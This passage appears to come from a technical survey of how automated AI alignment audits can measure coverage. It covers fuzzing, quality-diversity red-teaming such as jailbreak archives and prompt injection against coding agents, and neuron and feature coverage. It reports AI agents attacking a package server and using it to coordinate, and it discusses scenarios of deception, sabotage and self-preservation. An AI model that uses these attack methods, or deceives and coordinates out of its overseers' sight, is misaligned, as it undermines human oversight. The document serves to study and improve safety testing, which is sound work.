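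ASA-Fuzz uses several language model agents to prepare the search. One reads the source code and identifies the variables that describe the program's state, in this case the board's squares, written as a string of 64 characters. Another adds code that prints this string during play. A third writes mutation operators that use the current board, such as one that finds a legal jump for a knight. The fuzzer then keeps an input only if it produces a new state, and returns first to the state it found most recently, which pushes the search deeper into the game.

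In two hours, ASA-Fuzz reached more than 100,000 board positions, 929 times as many as AFL++. The median input in its corpus made about 25 effective moves, compared with about three for AFL++. Yet AFL++ covered slightly more transitions in the code, about 470 against 450, so code coverage alone would have ranked it higher. Yin and colleagues suggest that AFL++ was mostly exploring ways to have a move rejected.

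These results come from one program, and counting positions favors a fuzzer that searches for new ones. The evaluation reports positions and depth, but not whether any fuzzer triggered the bug. The state signal was also not enough by itself. SGFuzz, an older fuzzer that tracks state variables too, reached a median depth of only about two moves because its mutations seldom produced legal ones. VeriGrey's results similarly suggest that feedback helps only when there are good variants to select from.

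A chessboard is an unusually simple environment. An office or a cloud server has far too many details to treat every difference as a new state, so the auditor would have to summarize. It could compare the environment before and after each run and record which given files changed, which accounts appeared and what data left the network. This would reveal the change in Run D even if the target made it through a shell. But an agent that reads a colleague's passwords and does nothing with them leaves the environment unchanged, so an auditor looking for misuse of access also needs the tool log.

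### Listing workflows in advance

Recording new sequences or states as a search finds them doesn't show how many are left. A tester who knows the target's tools can instead list ways of combining them before running anything. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeAudit, which works this way.

In the main experiment, a language model received the target's tools and proposed 25 patterns of use, each with a way it could go wrong. For example, a search might return two matching accounts, or the agent might not check that a payment went through. The model then wrote 20 scenarios for each pattern, varying the user's job, the situation and how much authority the user gives the agent. In most of the resulting 500 test cases, the user means no harm.

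Chen and colleagues wanted to know how many of the resulting failures an existing benchmark would have missed. From each benchmark case, they extracted a short rule that would have prevented that case's failure. After removing redundant rules, they added the rest to the target's system prompt one at a time, each time rerunning the remaining failures and dropping any that had become safe. The benchmark's rules did not prevent the failures that were left.

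This procedure offers a practical way to tell whether two failures are the same, by checking whether one rule prevents both. It requires many reruns, though, and it can't compare runs in which nothing went wrong, so a search can't use it to recognize partial progress.

Chen and colleagues summarize their result as more than 20% residual unsafe behavior beyond existing benchmarks, but the rate varied widely. Across three older models and 12 environments from three benchmarks, it ranged from 5.6% to 78% and exceeded 20% in 19 of the 36 model-environment combinations. It stayed below 20% in every environment from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tool use. For GPT-5, it ranged from 6.6% to 13.4% across five environments. These figures are shares of the cases SafeAudit generated, so they don't estimate what fraction of all possible unsafe behavior the benchmarks miss.

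The procedure may also understate the rate of intermittent behaviors, because a case leaves the pool the first time its run looks safe. If a target misbehaves in 90% of runs and the rules have no effect on it, the case has only a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of staying in the pool through ten rounds.

Planning by workflow seemed to help. For GPT-4o-mini with email tools, 56.4% of SafeAudit's cases were still unsafe at the end, compared with 31.8% when a model wrote unsafe cases directly. SafeAudit had a higher rate than both this baseline and a second one based on risk categories in 31 of the 36 combinations. But SafeAudit doesn't use the results of one case to choose what to try next, and Chen and colleagues list such feedback as future work. Their experiment therefore supports making a good inventory before testing, but it isn't evidence for coverage guidance. An inventory may also miss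 uses that nobody intended. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used a package server as a message board, which a list of normal package-server workflows might well leave out.

### Whether misbehavior comes in stages

Suppose a misbehavior takes three steps, and the target takes each one in 10% of the runs that reach it. The chance of seeing all three in one audit is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so it takes an average of 1,000 independent audits to see them all. As in the four-byte example, a search that recognizes each step, saves the run at that point and continues from there needs far fewer attempts, about 10 + 10 + 10 = 30.

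VeriGrey's test on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, suggests that some failures follow this pattern. VeriGrey achieved nine of ten attacker goals, and the black-box baseline achieved six. For one of the goals that only VeriGrey achieved, the agent tried twice to follow the injected instructions and failed, using a different shell command each time, before a later attempt succeeded. Neither tool achieved the goal that required the agent to install a missing program first. The agent never installed the program, although it completed another part of the task in one VeriGrey run.

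The Hugging Face incident also had visible stages. In Slocum and colleagues' first environment, GLM 5.2 always attacked the package server but seldom left files on it. A search that detected writes to the server could have saved the few runs that left files and explored what another agent did when it found them. Slocum and colleagues did something similar by hand, giving each behavior its own environment.

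In both cases, though, people already knew what the final failure looked like. There is less reason to expect visible stages when a target misbehaves on its own initiative. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports 160 audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for code sabotage. The audits found no egregious scheming and only one case in which the target deliberated about sabotage unprompted. A single case gives a search very little to build on, and a log of tool calls wouldn't contain it because the target deliberates in text.

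When a useful stage appears, the auditor should save the conversation up to that point so that later audits can return to it, as Petri's rollback already allows within an audit. A real environment also has files and running programs that must match the saved conversation. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), agents that have to save to disk and relaunch their tools each time they go back either explore fewer alternatives or use a lot of time and memory. The paper proposes copying the live sandbox instead. With simulated tools, the environment exists only in the conversation, so saving it takes almost no time or memory.

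Findings from saved runs need careful reporting because they can overstate how often the target misbehaves. In the three-step example, the target would misbehave in 10% of attempts at the last stage, but the chance from a fresh start is still 0.1%. The rate is higher only because the search had already selected the runs in which the first two steps happened.

### When the auditor simulates the tools

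Simulated tools are easy to save, but their coverage is hard to measure. The `create_tool` function in Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri.tools* lets Petri's auditor add tools to the target's list during an audit. If the search rewards new tool names, the auditor can raise its coverage by renaming `read_file` as `open_document` and then as `fetch_record`. The target does the same thing each time, so the signal measures only how many names the auditor invents.

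Fixing the tool list in advance, as Petri Dish does, prevents this. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave Petri's auditor real tool definitions to make the auditor's scenarios more convincing. These definitions would also make tool coverage comparable between audits. If the auditor must invent tools, the search could group them by function rather than by name.

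Simulated states are harder to repair. If the target overwrites april.csv and then reads it back, the auditor has to return the new contents. If it returns the old ones, the environment has no consistent state to record. Invented files also differ from run to run, although the environment blueprints in the sabotage audits made Petri's runs significantly more consistent.

A more thorough solution is to use real components for the parts of the environment that matter, instead of simulating them. Meridian Labs' *Auditor Tools* explains how to have the auditor run real database queries and programs and pass the results to the target. Ordinary code can then read the state without a model interpreting it, but somebody has to build the database. A reasonable compromise would be to use real storage for the few objects whose changes count toward coverage, such as the expense records, and let the auditor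 make up the rest.

### When the tool record stays the same

Suppose that in a fifth run the office assistant leaves april.csv alone and emails the manager a false total. It calls the same tools in the same order as in run A, with arguments in the same classes, and changes none of the files it was given. Only the text of its messages and of the files it writes is different, and that text also varies from one honest run to the next, so neither tool calls nor file changes reveal the deception.

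Sycophancy may leave even less to record. In Petri's manic-episode seed, the target can do harm by encouraging the user, without calling a tool. The tool-call log is then empty whether the target encourages the trip to Nevada or urges the user to get some sleep. Chen and colleagues deliberately limit SafeAudit to harm done through tool calls, since an agent that pays the wrong account does damage regardless of what it writes.

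For an auditor with a broader remit, this limitation could make guided search worse than unguided search. A search that rewards new tool sequences would treat all conversations without tools as a single behavior it had already covered, and would shift its budget to scenarios with long chains of calls. It could then test for sycophancy less than an unguided auditor does. To avoid this, an auditor should apply tool-call coverage only to scenarios in which the target has consequential tools, and give conversations without tools a separate budget, guided by a signal that depends on what the target wrote.

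## Behavior categories as coverage

An auditor needs another signal for conversations where the target calls no tools. It can sort scenarios into named categories, such as "flattering a user in a hospital", and have a language model label each audit. Coverage is then the share of categories that the audits have reached. Several groups have built searches this way, mostly to find jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse.

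### Keeping the best example of each kind

The idea comes from quality-diversity search, a branch of evolutionary computing. An ordinary optimizer looks for the single best solution, while a quality-diversity search looks for the best solution of each kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe the standard algorithm, MAP-Elites. Their example is robot design, where the search looks for the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight:

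1. The user picks a score (speed) and a few descriptors (height and weight).
2. The user divides each descriptor into ranges. Five ranges of height and five of weight make a grid of 25 cells, called the archive.
3. The search makes some random designs, measures them, and puts each in its cell.
4. It picks a filled cell at random and mutates the design stored there.
5. It measures the speed, height and weight of the new design.
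6. If the matching cell is empty, the new design goes in. If another design is already there, the faster one stays.

Steps 4 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out. Like AFL, MAP-Elites keeps inputs that reach something new, but it also adds competition within each cell. A heavy robot never competes with a light one, so slow designs survive, and their descendants may be fast elsewhere on the grid. Mouret and Clune traced such lineages in an experiment with small neural networks. Most of the stored networks had a parent in a nearby cell, but their full lineages often crossed distant parts of the grid. MAP-Elites also found a better top score than an optimizer that searched only for the best score.

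Novelty search drops both the grid and the score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, reward each run for its distance from what other runs have done. The novelty of a run x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbors, μ₁ to μₖ, among current and stored runs:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

If a run's novelty ρ(x) is above a threshold, the run joins a permanent archive, which discourages the search from returning to old behavior. Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes with dead ends close to the goal. A search that rewarded closeness to the goal tended to get stuck in the dead ends. Novelty search, which rewarded only new behavior, reached the goal in significantly fewer trials.

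In a maze, the distance between two runs can be measured as the distance between where the robots stopped. Conversations have no equally obvious measure of distance, which may be why most of the work on language models uses grids.

### Grids of attacks

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applied MAP-Elites to language model testing. Its grid crossed ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, with ten attack styles, such as role play. In each of 2,000 iterations, the search chose a cell to fill, favoring cells whose stored prompts worked poorly. A language model then rewrote a prompt from another cell to fit the chosen one. The target answered the new prompt, and a judge compared this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The search kept the prompt that led to the less safe answer.

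About 92% of the final 100 prompts worked against small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. But a full grid did not guarantee variety, because one prompt can fit several categories. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed a filter that rejected rewrites too similar to their parents, the search reused its most effective prompts in many cells. The success rate rose to 99%, but a measure of shared phrasing across the archive rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

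Rainbow Teaming also doesn't check that a rewritten prompt belongs in its cell, so the label records only the intended category. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) instead used models to label the finished prompts, on a grid of 14 risks by 11 styles. By this stricter count, Rainbow Teaming covered 40%, 66% and 46% of the grid for three targets. Failed attacks may explain some of the missing coverage, because the risk label also depended on the target's answer.

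Wang and colleagues trained four small attacker models for 5,000 steps, gave each its own attack styles, and rewarded them for producing attacks in the requested cell. Their system covered 96% to 98% of the grid, but it had an advantage because its training rewarded the same kind of label that the evaluation counted. When an independent model relabeled the attack styles, the system's total score fell by 2% to 10% but remained higher than the other trained attackers' scores. They did not test other lists of categories, so the ranking may depend on this list.

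An auditor should also check labels after each run. If the seed instruction asks for a scenario without oversight and the auditor invents a manager who reads every message, the audit belongs in a different cell.

*T-MAP* (2026) applies the method to agents with tools, using a grid of eight risks by eight attack styles. With 300 prompts per environment, writing a fresh prompt each time led the agent to carry out the full harmful task in 10.0% of cells on average. Mutating stored prompts raised this to 32.5%. The full system, which also diagnoses earlier runs and records which tool-call transitions succeeded, reached 57.8%. A search can therefore combine categories with tool calls, using the grid to choose where to look and the tool-call record to help write the next prompt.

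### A small archive for an alignment audit

An archive for alignment audits could use three descriptors:

| Descriptor | Values |
|---|---|
| Misbehavior that the scenario invites | Deceiving the user, sycophancy, self-preservation, power-seeking, sabotage, helping with a harmful request |
| Setting | Company office, bank, hospital, software team, unattended overnight job |
| Oversight | A person approves each action, a person reads the logs later, nobody checks |

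These descriptors give 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 cells. The first descriptor is the misbehavior that the scenario *invites*, whether or not the target commits it. If the archive sorted audits by the misbehavior committed, a run without misbehavior would have no cell, so the auditor might keep returning to a scenario it had already tried many times.

Each cell holds a count of valid audits, the scenario that scored highest, and its score. One round of the search might go like this:

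1. The program picks the cell with the fewest valid audits. Suppose this is deception in a hospital where somebody reads the logs later, which has none.
2. It looks for a high-scoring scenario in the cells that differ in only one descriptor. It finds one set in a company office, in which the target hid an overspend from a manager and scored 7 out of 10.
3. It gives the auditor this scenario and the new cell as a seed instruction. The auditor invents a scheduling assistant that compiles waiting times for a monthly report, in a month when one ward missed its target.
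4. The assistant reports the miss honestly, and the judge gives it a 1 for deception.
5. A labeling model that doesn't know the requested cell reads the transcript. If it picks the same cell, the count there goes from zero to one. If it notices that a nurse approved every message, the audit counts toward a different cell.

The office scenario stays in its own cell, and the hospital cell now holds an honest run with a score of 1. The next round goes to another neglected cell.

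Mouret and Clune note that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if a search can reach any cell directly, because it could then try them all. An auditor that writes scenarios on request can nearly do that, so working through the 90 cells should provide most of the coverage. Samvelyan and colleagues' experiment with trivia questions supports this. A version of their method that wrote every question from scratch filled 90% of its grid, compared with 97% for the version that built on stored questions.

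Stored examples probably help more with finding failures inside a cell, as the rise from 10.0% to 32.5% in *T-MAP* suggests. But those prompts asked for harmful actions, and a trick that works for one harmful request often works for another. It is less clear that an office scenario that tempts a target to lie would help find lies in a hospital scenario.

The search also has little to build on when the target behaves well. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, ran a similar search against four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best score was 0.4 out of 1 for every attack strategy, so no strategy looked more promising than another. A well-aligned target in an audit would likewise score 1 out of 10 almost everywhere, and the archive would then do little more than record what had been tried.

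### What an empty cell means

According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may stay empty because nothing can fill it or because the search failed to find something that does. If an audit archive stores only misbehavior, a cell may also stay empty because the target behaved well.

Eight of the 90 cells above are impossible. Six combine an unattended job with approval of each action, which nobody is there to give. Three combine an unattended job with sycophancy, which needs a user to flatter. One cell is in both groups. An auditor can therefore fill at most 82 cells, or 91% of the grid, and if it reports more, some of its labels are wrong.

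It is often hard to tell why a cell in a published archive is empty. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mapped three models on a grid with two descriptors, the indirectness of the request and the authority that the user claims. Each descriptor had 25 steps, giving 625 cells, and each search ran for 15,000 iterations. For comparison, they ran PAIR with the same number of queries. PAIR keeps no archive and uses an attacker model to repeatedly rewrite a prompt to get a more harmful answer.

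| Target | Cells filled, MAP-Elites | Cells filled, PAIR | Cells with a failure, MAP-Elites | Cells with a failure, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63% | 61% | 370 | 291 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 63% | 146 | 73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 72% | 59% | 0 | 0 |

MAP-Elites achieved its highest coverage on GPT-5-Mini, the one model with no failures, so coverage alone doesn't show whether a model is safe. More surprisingly, PAIR nearly matched the coverage of MAP-Elites on one model and far exceeded it on another, without a grid to guide its search. MAP-Elites still found more cells with failures on both models that had any, an advantage the coverage figures don't reflect.

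Munshi and colleagues suggest that MAP-Elites covered little of the grid for GPT-OSS-20B because large parts of the grid resist the search's mutations. PAIR filled 395 cells for the same model and MAP-Elites filled 227, so at least 168 of the cells MAP-Elites left empty could be filled. The model's good behavior might explain some of the other empty cells. The settings include a minimum quality of 0.05 for empty cells. If a prompt has to reach that score to enter a cell, a cell where the model always refuses outright would look the same as an untested one.

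Mitra's archive was even emptier. It had 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six text encodings and six prompt lengths. Runs of up to 30 generations, with 30 prompts per generation, filled 36 cells (17%), and the number of filled cells stopped growing around generation 20. Mitra interprets this plateau as a sign that the budget was large enough to explore the space. But growth may also have stopped because the program couldn't produce many of the lengths, since it built its prompts from templates around one generic request.

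Empty cells can also distort the reported success rate. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), which studies Google's Gemma models using a similar grid of 252 cells, defines the success rate as the share of stored attacks that work. By this definition, a search that filled only ten cells, all with successful attacks, would score 100%, so the rate is hard to interpret without the number of filled cells.

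An audit archive can avoid most of this confusion by recording every valid attempt, including those in which nothing went wrong. Each cell would then show a result such as "no audits", "impossible, because nobody is there to flatter" or "29 audits, highest score 2". Running 29 audits in each of the 82 possible cells, enough to catch most behaviors that appear in 10% of runs, would take 2,378 audits, or about 40 hours at one audit a minute. A large developer could run that many, since the total is close to the 2,100 transcripts per model in Treutlein and colleagues' sabotage experiment. The audits would still miss most behaviors that appear in one run in a thousand.

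### Writing the plan before the tests

Engineers who test self-driving cars use grids too, in a method called coverage-driven verification. They first write a coverage plan that lists dimensions (such as weather, road type and the behavior of other drivers), the values each can take, and how often to test each one. A simulator then generates random scenarios within the plan, and a program counts the combinations that came up and the failures in each. The engineers direct the next batch toward the gaps, and they revise the plan when a failure reveals a dimension they left out.

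Auditors have good reason to do the same. Many newer self-driving cars rely on one large neural network, so engineers can't check their parts separately, and language models have the same problem. A plan lets testers divide up the situations the system may face rather than the system itself. It also makes findings more useful. If a model deceives users mainly when it works in banks and nobody is checking, a developer who knows this can retrain the model on such cases or keep it out of them. An average score across all audits would hide this pattern. Writing the plan can also reveal gaps before any test runs, as counting the test prompts for each rule in OpenAI's Model Spec did.

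To reduce the number of tests, engineers often cover every *pair* of values instead of every full combination, and choose the rest at random. The 90-cell archive has 30 pairs of misbehavior and setting, 18 of misbehavior and oversight, and 15 of setting and oversight. Setting aside the impossible cells, 30 well-chosen audits cover all 63 pairs, since each audit covers three. This saves more audits as the number of dimensions grows. A fourth descriptor with four values would expand the full grid to 360 cells, but 30 audits would still be enough to cover every pair. However, 30 audits visit at most a third of the original 90 cells, so they could easily miss a failure that depends on one exact combination of three values.

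The comparison with cars has limits. A language model may behave better when a scenario looks like a test, a problem that doesn't arise with cars in simulators. Engineers also know a good deal about what makes driving dangerous, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what makes language models behave badly.

### Categories nobody listed

The main objection to a grid is that it can't contain a category its designers didn't imagine. For instance, none of the six misbehaviors in the example archive describes what the agents did in the Hugging Face incident. A labeling model that had to choose one might have put an agent's request for help under power-seeking, or treated it as ordinary teamwork. The auditor could have filled every possible cell without anyone learning that agents might cooperate this way.

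A grid can also hide differences inside a cell. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, only one of the two configurations led agents to post requests for help. Both would probably fall in the same cell of the example archive, so an auditor that tried only the configuration without those posts might mark the cell as safe.

Samvelyan and colleagues found a similar problem when they used their archives to repair a model. After they trained Llama 2 to refuse prompts from 12 archives, the success rate of prompts from three other archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. But a new search on the retrained model still reached 39%. That search used the same 100 categories, so it must have found new attacks inside cells that had looked safe in the first test.

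In coverage-driven verification, engineers revise the plan when they find that a category is missing. An auditor can do the same with little effort by letting the labeling model answer "other" and describe what happened in a sentence. A person reads these descriptions and adds a category when several describe the same thing. This works only if some audit happens to find the new behavior, so part of the budget should go to audits without an assigned cell. A fifth might be a reasonable start, though no experiment described here tests any particular share.

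### Replacing categories with text distance

Another response is to give up the fixed list and reward distance from earlier attempts, as novelty search does. For text, researchers usually measure distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *AutoRISE* (2026), a system that writes jailbreaks, counts a prompt as novel if its similarity to every prompt from the last three cycles is below 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. Novelty makes up only 10% of the overall score, while success makes up 60%. A search could also return to an idea four cycles later and get credit for it again. Novelty search keeps a permanent archive partly to prevent this.

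Distances can also produce categories that nobody wrote down. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) groups similar prompts into "species", and a new species can form whenever a search finds prompts unlike the others. The paper compares measuring similarity with embeddings to measuring it with a model that estimates whether two texts imply each other.

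The choice of measure strongly affected how prompts were grouped. On a fixed set of 3,139 prompts, embeddings produced 167 species, and 1.7% of their members were off topic. The implication measure produced ten species, one of which held 96% of the grouped prompts, and 81% of all members were off topic. In live searches of 2,000 prompts each, with ten runs per version, the embedding version ended with a median of 55 species and the implication version with two. Yet the 50 best prompts from each had the same median score of 0.80. An auditor might therefore report 55 kinds of behavior with one measure and two with another, without finding anything more or less harmful.

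Both measures also compare prompts rather than what the target does, and Shelar and Desell acknowledge that different text doesn't establish different model behavior. *T-MAP* provides some evidence of this. Its four simpler methods had the same average similarity between prompts, 0.52, but the number of distinct tool sequences in their successful attacks ranged from 1.2 to 12.8. Much of that range comes from the success rates, since a method that succeeds in 1.9% of 64 cells has only about 1.2 attacks to count. Still, the text measure didn't show that one method elicited far more varied behavior from the agent than another.

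An auditor could measure the target's replies instead, but differences in wording would still mislead the search. A target can urge the manic user to get some sleep in a hundred ways, and a search that rewards distance may keep many of them. Treating different behaviors as the same is a more serious mistake. Suppose the office assistant should report spring expenses of $48,200 but reports $41,200. The honest and dishonest emails differ by one digit, so their embeddings are nearly identical, and the search would discard the lie as a repeat.

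It is probably better to have a model compare each reply with the facts of the scenario and describe what the target did in one plain sentence, and then to measure the distance between these sentences. "Reported the correct total" and "left out part of April's spending" are much further apart than the two emails, and a hundred versions of the advice to sleep all get roughly the same sentence. But if the model overlooks the missing money, it will write "reported the total" for both emails, and the search will again treat them as the same.

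## Internal activations as coverage

Two nearly identical emails can come from very different processes inside a model. Before a language model writes each word, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. When the office assistant knowingly reports too low a total for the spring expenses, its activations plausibly differ from those of an assistant that added wrong and sent the same email. A search that measured coverage in activations might therefore keep the lie as something new, and might even separate sandbagging from honest failure.

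Researchers have measured coverage inside neural networks since 2017, mostly in image classifiers, and the results have been disappointing. Newer methods measure coverage over units that are closer to concepts than individual neurons are, but these units have reliability problems too.

### Counting neurons

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each one combines numbers from the layer before and outputs a single number. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting these neurons because code coverage told them so little. For most of the systems they tested, one random input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. Their measure is the share of neurons that at least one test drives above a threshold:

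neuron coverage = (neurons with an output above t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

A neuron with a high output strongly affects the next layer, while one with an output of zero has no effect. Pei and colleagues therefore treat an active neuron much like a branch that a program has taken. But whether a neuron counts as active depends on a threshold t that someone has to choose, whereas a branch is either taken or not. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons, where the same input covers four (67%) at a threshold of 0 and one (17%) at 0.75.

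Later variants replace the fixed threshold with the range of outputs that each neuron produces on the training data:

| Criterion | What counts as covered |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A neuron whose output exceeds a fixed threshold |
| Range coverage | Each of k equal sections of a neuron's normal range that some test reaches |
| Boundary coverage | An output below a neuron's normal minimum or above its normal maximum |
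| Upper-boundary coverage | An output above a neuron's normal maximum |

Suppose a neuron's output runs from 0 to 10 on the training data, and the tester divides this range into ten sections. Tests that produce outputs of 2.3, 2.7 and 8.1 cover two of the ten sections. This range coverage resembles AFL's coarse buckets for loop counts. An output of 12 adds nothing to range coverage, but it counts toward both kinds of boundary coverage, which reward inputs that push the network into unusual states.

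Pei and colleagues built a search that altered images to make several similar networks disagree about them and to activate new neurons. Disagreement served as the oracle, since at least one network had to be wrong. In one case, a self-driving network correctly steered left, but when the same image was slightly darker, it steered right, into a guardrail. The search found thousands of such errors in 15 models. Because it was aimed at disagreement as well as coverage, its success doesn't show that coverage helped. Pei and colleagues write that high coverage alone may not reveal many errors.

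### The case against neuron coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising coverage leads to better tests. They took two standard attack algorithms, which alter an image slightly to make a network give a wrong output, and added a term that rewards more varied activations. They then generated over 200,000 test images in 2,095 sets for eight models and checked whether the sets with higher coverage were better.

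Only two of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and successful attacks, and 33 showed a negative one. Images also tended to look less natural as coverage rose, with a negative correlation between coverage and naturalness in 44 of 64 results. In some cases, the networks' answers increasingly favored certain classes, because those classes activate more neurons than others and the search moved toward them.

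These results are correlations. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a search, but they don't conclude that it is useless. Their result on natural-looking images should particularly worry auditors, because the strangest scenarios may both activate the most new neurons and look the most like tests.

Other studies reached similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that improving coverage did not make a network more robust. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the earlier successes testers credited to high coverage probably came from searching for adversarial inputs.

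### A test on language models

Most of this work used image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on six language models released between 2018 and 2023, including BERT, GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA. It compared seven criteria: the four in the table above with some thresholds changed, two based on how the neurons in a layer vary together, and one based on causal links between layers. The tasks included classifying news, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, translating and summarizing.

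In their main classification experiment, Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. One had a small change that left the model's answer the same, such as "Htow" for "How", and the other had a small change that made the answer wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". A useful coverage signal should rise more for the errors than for the harmless changes, which they call noise.

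Adding errors raised boundary coverage only slightly more than adding noise did. With errors, Llama-2's boundary coverage rose from 45% to between 62% and 68%, depending on the attack. In models of the same type as Llama-2, errors raised boundary coverage by 22.1 percentage points and noise raised it by 21.6. Across all the criteria and types of model, Ren and colleagues put the extra coverage from errors at 0.32%, although a calculation in their results section gives 0.28%.

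At least one result was better than this average. In models of Llama-2's type, which include most of today's chat models, plain neuron coverage at the highest threshold rose by 4.1 points with errors and 1.9 points with noise, a statistically significant difference. Still, a fuzzer that kept every input with new coverage would have filled its corpus with harmless typos.

At low thresholds, the original texts often left nothing more to cover. BERT's coverage on these texts was already 1.000 at a threshold of 0.25, so no further test could have raised it. At 0.75, it was 0.830. Llama-2's coverage started at 0.966 at the lower threshold and 0.371 at the higher one. A threshold that works for one model may therefore be useless for another.

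### Better at measuring variety

Coverage did much better at detecting a repetitive set of tests. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two sets made by padding a small sample of them with slightly altered copies, one as large as the original and one larger. The criteria ranked all three sets correctly in 26 of 33 configurations. In 30 of 33, they also gave the highest score to texts from two classes rather than one. Most of the failures came from low thresholds, where coverage was already close to its maximum, or from the criteria based on how neurons vary together.

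This suggests that activation coverage could help detect when an auditor keeps inventing the same kind of scenario. If 500 audits activate almost nothing that the first 50 didn't, the scenarios are probably too similar. But category labels can reveal the same problem without access to the target's activations, and near copies can be found by comparing the texts themselves.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search. Their loop was very similar to AFL's, except that it looked for errors instead of crashes. It started from 1,000 texts and generated 10,000 variants by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words.

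| Guidance | Error-causing inputs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Upper-boundary coverage | 1,801 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

The three criteria together raised the success rate from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, but the results table supports the larger figure. Plain neuron coverage gained only 15 inputs, and chance would often produce a difference of about 50. Boundary coverage did better, which makes some sense because unusual activations are at least a sign of unusual input.

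The comparison may also favor guidance unfairly. Ren and colleagues describe their baseline as random mutation of the initial texts, whereas the guided search also mutated variants it had kept. Its edits could accumulate over several rounds, and a text with more edits is more likely to fool a classifier. This could explain why the criteria that left more room for new coverage also produced more errors. A fairer baseline would keep the same number of variants but choose them at random.

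These results may not carry over directly to audits. The models are old, and the largest has 7 billion parameters. An "error" in the study is a wrong label or a worse translation, so the results can't show whether deception or sabotage produces distinctive activations. The inputs were short, at most 128 or 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over the whole text.

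Averaging would be a bigger problem in a long audit. Suppose a neuron outputs 8 on the ten tokens where the assistant decides to hide the overspend, and 0 on the other 4,990 it writes. The average is 0.016, which is below any sensible threshold. *LeCov* (2024), which adapts neuron coverage to language models, avoids this by checking each generation step separately. One of its criteria counts a neuron if it activates at any step, and another only if it activates more than a set number of times.

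### From neurons to features

Even with better counting, a neuron is an awkward unit of coverage because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. If a neuron responds to both hospital schedules and concealment, an ordinary scheduling task covers it, and finding concealment later adds no coverage.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. It is a second, much smaller network that learns to rewrite the target's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list. The items are called features. In the version that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Less is Enough*, the autoencoder multiplies an activation vector x by a matrix W and sets any negative results to zero, which gives the feature activations z. It then uses the same matrix to turn z back into an approximation of x, written x̂. Training minimizes

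‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction of the activations. The second adds up the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of that push. The list contains many more features than x has numbers, so each feature can specialize. In Li and colleagues' autoencoder, one feature activated on questions about whom to rob and another on requests for help with cheating on a test. Many features have nothing to do with behavior, such as one that activated on the word "According".

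Li and colleagues define coverage over these features. A feature counts as active in a text if its highest activation on any token exceeds a threshold δ. They take a large collection of relevant texts as a reference and have a language model pick out the features that matter for the task. Then

feature activation coverage = (relevant features active in the new data) / (relevant features active in the reference data)

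An auditor could measure coverage against real conversations with the target. If those conversations activate 400 relevant features and the audits have activated 300 of them, coverage is 75%. The other 100 features indicate situations that users create and the auditor hasn't. The auditor should count only features that appear in both the audits and the real conversations, because otherwise strange scenarios could compensate for missing ordinary ones and even push coverage above 100%.

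Li and colleagues used their measure to create training data rather than to find misbehavior. For each missing feature, they had a language model write texts based on the feature's description. They picked one text that activated the feature strongly and one that activated it weakly, had the model write more texts with those two as examples, and kept the new ones that activated the feature strongly enough. An auditor could turn missing features into scenarios in a similar way.

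The method worked well for training. Coverage correlated at 0.95 with performance at detecting toxic messages, while standard measures of variety in wording, grammar and embeddings correlated only weakly with improvement. This suggests that features can capture relevant differences that text distance misses. But a model naturally learns more from training data that covers more of the relevant topics, and this experiment doesn't show whether an audit that activates more features finds more misbehavior.

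### Unreliable features

A coverage search gives most of its credit to features that have rarely or never appeared, which are the ones researchers trust least. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2025) uses features to steer what a model writes about, but ignores any feature that activates on fewer than 20 of its reference prompts because measurements of that feature can be unreliable. The paper also shows that a single feature may activate on unrelated text. One feature in a Gemma model responded to both a legal phrase about a breach and a mention of Gaelic festivals.

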